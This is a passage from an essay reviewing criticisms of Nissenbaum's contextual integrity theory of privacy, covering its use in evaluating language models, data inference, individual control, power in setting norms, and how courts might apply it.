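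Surveys also measure opinions, which may differ from norms. A majority might dislike a doctor's duty to report an infectious disease even though the duty serves public health. Martin and Nissenbaum wrote in 2017 that popular opinion is only one determinant of legitimate expectations. Martin and Katie Shilton found in 2016 that expectations about mobile apps vary with individual characteristics as well as context, and Diamantis infers that a court's ruling for one user might not even guide a case about another user in the same context. But norms belong to groups, so differences between individuals' expectations don't imply a separate norm for each user. Diamantis has a stronger case for doubting that rulings would carry over between contexts, since Nissenbaum declines in her book to offer general prescriptions for whole families of technologies.

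### What researchers leave out

In a 2017 review of computer scientists' use of the theory, Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum found that they neglected its normative part, varied in how well they understood the theory, and tended to put users at the centre. Designers could build a system around roles and permissions more easily than around an argument about the purposes of education.

Research on language models has repeated the pattern. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine papers from 2023 and 2024 that used contextual integrity to evaluate chatbots or AI agents, and checked them against Nissenbaum's four theses:

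| Thesis | Papers that followed it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform to contextual norms | 0 |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 |
| Moral evaluation tests the norms | 0 |

Most of the nine papers kept the five-part description of information flows but combined it with another idea of privacy, such as keeping sensitive data secret or sharing as little as possible. They replaced norms with laws, annotators' ratings or instructions like "share minimal information with third parties". One group had eight annotators judge whether flows were appropriate, and another used some of its own authors. None of the papers mentioned the method of moral evaluation, although three explicitly left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope.

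Shvartzshnaider and Duddu blame inadequate application of the theory, and accept that such work can be useful if researchers do not claim to measure privacy as Nissenbaum defines it. Their findings also lend some support to the theory's critics. Two of the research groups described defining privacy norms as an open problem, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose deliberation among academics, officials and industry professionals as the remedy. That may be the right way to settle a norm for a hospital's chatbot, but it does not help an engineer who needs ten thousand labelled test cases by the end of the month. Nissenbaum wrote in 2015 that experts in health care or education, rather than privacy specialists, are best placed to identify the norms of their fields, and that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the possible information flows in daily life.

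### Use, and data without meaning

Nissenbaum's 2019 article raises a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on the context. Datta argues that the theory needs a sixth parameter, use. A search company might use the same log to correct spelling or to estimate which users are desperate for a loan, and the five existing parameters (sender, recipient, subject, information type and terms of transmission) could be identical in both cases. American health and financial privacy rules often refer to use, and the 2016 survey had already included it among the three details it varied. Nissenbaum also says that the purpose of manipulating voters mattered in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data.

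Adding use would fill a gap in the theory but also change it, because using information is different from passing it on. Privacy could no longer be defined simply as the appropriate *flow* of information, and Nissenbaum has not revised the definition to include use.

The other difficulty concerns what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, readings from motion sensors and bare GPS coordinates. Norms govern information that people understand, like a diagnosis or a home address. Nobody has a norm about an electrical pulse, even though the pulse may record a click, which may be a search for syphilis. Nissenbaum describes a manufacturer of smart lighting who could not see how to design for privacy because the system collected only temperature, light and motion. Those readings can reveal who is in which room. An engineer designing a system may not know what someone will later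 be able to infer from its readings.

Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold data does not automatically include permission to draw inferences from it. A shop may know what a customer buys, but the norms for information about pregnancy still apply if it infers from her purchases that she is pregnant. Sometimes the possible inference justifies tighter rules for the raw data, as happened with American social security numbers once their role in identity fraud became clear. She thinks it is untenable to wait for each harmful inference to come to light, so companies should disclose such inferences and have to prove that they do no harm. She admits that she has no clear set of recommendations. She also notes that consent does not solve the problem either, since people cannot meaningfully choose to share data whose significance they do not understand. In the 2016 survey, people responded more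 to a meaningful place, such as a hospital, than to GPS coordinates, even though the coordinates are more precise.

If AI could infer anything from anything, protecting particular types of information would be pointless. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this conclusion "privacy nihilism" in their 2025 chapter and reply that it relies on exaggerated claims about AI. Developers often force a complex concept to fit whatever data they have, a fault the chapter calls "conceptual overfitting". A system that is supposed to read someone's character from a photograph may be measuring something much cruder. The type of information therefore still matters, along with who is involved and how they use it. This reply works well against bogus inferences but less well against accurate ones, which become more common as the systems improve.

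## Does the theory neglect individual control and unequal power?

Contextual integrity can easily describe, and might well justify, the American rule that lets a psychiatrist keep patients from seeing their own psychotherapy notes. Anyone who thinks of privacy as control will find it odd that a theory of privacy could give patients so little say. Other critics care less about individual choice than about who had the power to set the norms.

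### When a person disagrees with the norm

Suppose a woman does not want her doctor to send her records to the only specialist nearby, who is her cousin. Patients generally accept that doctors share records with specialists when treatment requires it. If this norm does not require her consent, the flow conforms to it, and her refusal does not affect the result of the method's first stage.

Gstrein and Beaulieu (2022), in *How to protect privacy in a datafied society?*, warn that a shift from individual rights to contextual norms may push autonomy and dignity into the background. Someone who disagrees with the majority, or with a powerful company, would find it harder to insist on a personal choice. They also describe an approach that starts from the individual. In 1983, in a dispute over a census, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination".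 The court derived this right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality, and a citizen can invoke it even if everyone else is willing to answer the census.

Michael Birnhack has made the fullest case for control. His *We need a strong privacy theory* classed Nissenbaum's account as explanatory and called for a theory that also has a normative element. He argued that people should decide when, what and how to tell others about themselves, and that reducing this ability violates their dignity as autonomous agents. The label "explanatory" is unfair to Nissenbaum's theory because it includes a moral evaluation. Birnhack's later *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that control can supply the "missing normative element" in contextual integrity. Nissenbaum lists many values without ranking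 them, and control would at least provide the default that the person decides.

Birnhack's main complaint is that critics of control reduce it to notice and consent, the model in which a company may collect data once people are told and agree or do not refuse. The critics then infer from the many failures of consent that control is the wrong goal. Birnhack thinks people should keep control after a company has collected their data and be able to exercise it again at what he calls "data meeting points". The rights in European law to correct or erase one's data look like examples. He also pictures the justifications for privacy as concentric circles, running from the person through social interactions and the community to the state, and thinks control serves all of them, not only the individual.

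In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Birnhack (2023) also said that control can guide decisions when data cross from one context to another. This would help with a search log that mixes questions about illness, divorce and running shoes. Contextual norms may require treating each query differently, but the searcher can make one decision about the whole log.

### What Nissenbaum says about consent

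In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum wrote that the right to privacy is "neither a right to control personal information" nor a right to restrict access to it. In 2019 she objected to the "chokehold" of subject control as the "sole arbiter of privacy". She treats consent as just one transmission principle. A norm may call for a parent's consent instead of the subject's, and may treat consent as necessary, sufficient, or both. She suggests, however, that the designers of an app for use among friends might justifiably make the subject's consent the condition for every information flow.

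Nissenbaum argues against notice and consent in the 2011 essay. She raises some familiar defects, including that privacy policies are long and legalistic, that companies change them at will, and that refusing may have such serious social or financial consequences that people's agreement is hardly free. She thinks the shorter notices and better-timed choices that many critics propose cannot fix these defects, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow, condition and exception is too long for people to read or understand, but a short one, in the style of a nutrition label, leaves out the details that would change their minds, such as which business partners get the data and what those partners have promised. She guesses that only a handful of experts could piece together the full account for online advertising, and it would soon be out of date.

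An obvious objection is that patients consent to surgery without understanding it either. Nissenbaum replies that surgical consent works because it is backed by doctors' years of training, state certification, professional codes, oversight by other doctors, and a system meant to protect the patient's welfare. Online consent lacks these assurances, but she accepts that notice and consent may be the best available approach until similar ones develop.

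This is a strong argument, but Birnhack can accept most of it, since his essay expressly sets aside how well notice and consent represents control. *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, a response to Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy*, separates three criticisms that are easily confused: that notice and consent has failed, that nobody can manage their own data in modern digital conditions, and that control should not be a central value of privacy law. Birnhack concedes consent's many failures and wants to amend it. The second criticism is harder for him to answer, because continuous control means more decisions. Someone deciding whether to erase a profile needs to know what the company does with it, and so faces the transparency paradox again. His best response may be to borrow Nissenbaum's point about surgery and argue that good background rules would make each decision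 less demanding.

Nissenbaum relies on the purposes of a context to decide whether control deserves its central place. In her public health example, those purposes can outweigh a patient's wishes, because officials who combine many patients' information can contain disease and locate toxic chemicals or restaurants with poor hygiene.

Birnhack would probably allow the same flow, because he accepts that competing interests can justifiably override privacy. He would call it a justified violation, whereas for Nissenbaum an appropriate flow involves no loss of privacy. Birnhack wants a theory to identify the minimum necessary violation and acknowledge what people are giving up, so officials would have to explain why they need names when a count of cases might do. Nissenbaum's analyst could ask the same question while weighing patients' interests, but defining privacy as appropriate flow does not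 require it.

Contagious disease is also a favourable example for Nissenbaum, since one patient's refusal endangers other people. The woman with the cousin endangers nobody except perhaps herself. Nissenbaum could still support her on the grounds that patients who cannot trust their doctors stay away. A defender of control would accept that conclusion but reject the reason for it. If the woman would keep seeing her doctor regardless, the argument from the purposes of health care mostly no longer applies, leaving only her autonomy, a value to which the theory assigns no fixed weight. Nissenbaum has a good answer to the claim that privacy is simply control, but she has not shown why a competent adult's informed refusal shouldn't normally prevail when nobody else is at risk.

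### People with no say in the norms

McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, doubt that individual control would protect the people who most need privacy. Someone who does their banking on public wifi may understand the risk and have no other connection. Telling such people to manage their privacy better amounts to blaming the victim. But McDonald and Forte also criticize norms, because a group's most privileged members often set them.

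They illustrate this with two studies of open collaboration projects such as Wikipedia. One interviewed contributors who had privacy concerns. A medical student had stopped adding information about women's health to Wikipedia to avoid pushback. Another contributor, who feared unwelcome attention in her home country of Iran, asked "braver" friends from elsewhere to post anything that might look political. The other study interviewed the organisations that run such projects, which saw anonymous posting mainly as a way to make it easy for newcomers to start. A later analysis of Wikipedia's public mailing lists found that the views of vulnerable people seldom came up when the community discussed anonymity. Those with the most to fear had kept quiet or left, so they took no part in setting the norms, which continued to leave out their concerns.

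McDonald and Forte trace the problem to Michael Walzer, whose idea of separate social spheres Nissenbaum borrowed. They quote the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who objected that a theory of justice based on shared understandings works worst where domination is most complete. When one group dominates a society more thoroughly, there is less dissent, so its arrangements are more easily taken to reflect shared understandings.

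McDonald and Forte's alternative starts from vulnerability, with researchers looking first at the people whom a privacy violation is most likely to reach and would hurt most. Researchers would draw on intersectional feminism, which studies how disadvantages of race, gender and class compound one another, and queer-Marxist theory, which adds the economic pressures that force people to give up information. An analyst looking at an app store, for example, would ask whether its usual privacy terms are an acceptable risk for someone whose partner is stalking them. McDonald and Forte do not insist on abandoning contextual integrity. More modestly, they propose that researchers who interview people about norms stop relying on the safest and most accessible members of a group.

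The Wikipedia case shows how norms can leave people out, but it did not test contextual integrity, because the organisations were not applying Nissenbaum's method. McDonald and Forte also write that the theory assumes everyone in a context will experience the effects of a privacy violation equally. This is wrong about the theory's moral evaluation, in which the analyst first identifies who wins and who loses. Still, she can only count the interests she has heard about, and she can easily miss people who have already gone silent. Better interviewing would address this without changing the theory.

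Nissenbaum had conceded much of the point about power a year earlier. She allowed that the settlement behind entrenched norms might be a fiction that suits "society's powerful, the entitled", and hoped that the moral evaluation would expose such cases. That hope is reasonable for injustices an outsider can see, such as the ones van de Poel described that breach no norm. But she does not say who should carry out the evaluation or whom they should consult. Okin's objection also applies to the evaluators, because they grew up with the same conventions.

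Others who use the theory have begun to work on this. In *The 7th PrivaCI report*, which records the 2025 symposium on contextual integrity, Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider (2025) describe the role of power in the theory as "under-theorized". Gianclaudio Malgieri, of Leiden University, proposed there that the theory add parameters for vulnerability. Malgieri would treat vulnerability as a matter of layers, because a label that fits everybody loses its force. The proposal would also require less proof of vulnerability where the imbalance of power is greater. This might help a user who depends on one platform for work, friends and news, but Malgieri presented no empirical results.

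### The theory in a courtroom

Diamantis considers how power affects the enforcement of norms, rather than how they are set. He thinks real judges tend to favour business, but he predicts that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, companies would win even if judges were neutral and sincerely tried to apply it, for reasons that build on one another.

The first is that unclear standards favour the side that can pay for better lawyers when a case turns on how to describe the context and which values to stress. Complexity has the same effect even if the theory has a right answer for every case, because somebody has to explain the data flows to the judge. Diamantis cites Nissenbaum's own remark about the handful of experts and expects most of them to work for the highest bidder.

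Companies also have advantages that a rich individual would lack. They want roughly the same outcome in every case, and they design the platforms whose context the judge must characterise. A judge looking for written evidence of what both sides expected may well turn to the privacy policy, since most users clicked "I agree". Privacy policies could then regain much of the influence that Nissenbaum wanted to take from them.

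Finally, judges' mistakes accumulate in companies' favor, an effect Diamantis calls a one-way ratchet. Suppose a supermarket sells its loyalty-card records to a health insurer. If a judge wrongly forbids the sale, the supermarket can change a detail, perhaps by selling monthly totals, and try again. Shoppers have no similar way to force a new hearing if a judge wrongly allows it. People gradually come to expect such sales, so the next judge who consults the norms finds the sales consistent with them.

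The ratchet does not require biased judges. If each judge has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a practice, the rulings are independent, and one approval is enough, the company has a better than even chance of success after seven attempts. With a clearer rule that reduced the chance of error to one in fifty, it would need 35 attempts. Real rulings are not independent, because an early loss sets a precedent against the company, and litigation costs money. Even so, an unclear standard could make a large difference to a party that can keep trying.

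Diamantis's argument is weaker where it assumes that clear rules protect individuals. Notice and consent is a fairly clear rule, and by his own account it has let companies do almost anything they disclose. Norms also do not always follow the law. The Supreme Court's 1928 wiretapping decision did not stop Americans from coming to rely on private telephone calls, and respondents to Martin and Nissenbaum's survey objected to some uses of records that had long been open to the public. Diamantis says that contextual integrity offers no way to return norms to an earlier state, but since 2019 Nissenbaum has required norms to be legitimate, so a judge could reject one that arose from a bad ruling. However, the judge would have to rely on the theory's moral evaluation, where better-paid lawyers have the most room to argue.

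Nissenbaum's work suggests another solution, in which regulators apply the theory instead of judges. She recommends that regulators use the five parameters to write precise rules, for instance by restricting certain recipients or changing the transmission principle. A court would then apply the rule, as it does with psychotherapy notes, without having to decide what health care is for. But Diamantis chose to study judges partly because they are better insulated from industry than legislators and regulators are, so while this approach would reduce the advantage of hiring expensive lawyers, it would increase the advantage of hiring expensive lobbyists.

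Diamantis predicts how courts would behave and does not measure how any have behaved. He admits that the lawsuit he imagines is somewhat far-fetched, because most American privacy statutes do not let individuals sue, though he thinks this only makes things worse for them. He does not claim that a rival theory would do better, and writes that contextual integrity "may still be the best theory available" and may erode privacy more slowly than the others.

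He suggests three repairs: describing contexts from the point of view of one party, such as the consumer; ranking the values; and banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places, even if people get used to them. He wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity. The first repair would be hard to reconcile with Nissenbaum's view that appropriate flows accommodate many interests, not only those of the data subject.

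Outright limits may be easier to fit into the theory. Five months before Diamantis's article appeared, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin, who ran the surveys with Nissenbaum, presented a similar proposal at the 2025 symposium. Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider report that the three would add a minimum standard of human dignity that applies in every context. The standard comes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A data flow would be unjust if it pushed any of ten basic capabilities, such as bodily health or affiliation with others, below a minimum level, and a gain in one could not make up for a loss in another. A workplace health programme that helped employees get fitter would fail this standard if it led colleagues to shut some of them out. Roemmich, Schaub and Martin point out that Walzer himself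 later accepted the need for minimum moral standards, and they asked other users of the theory whether a universal standard can be consistent with the rest of it.
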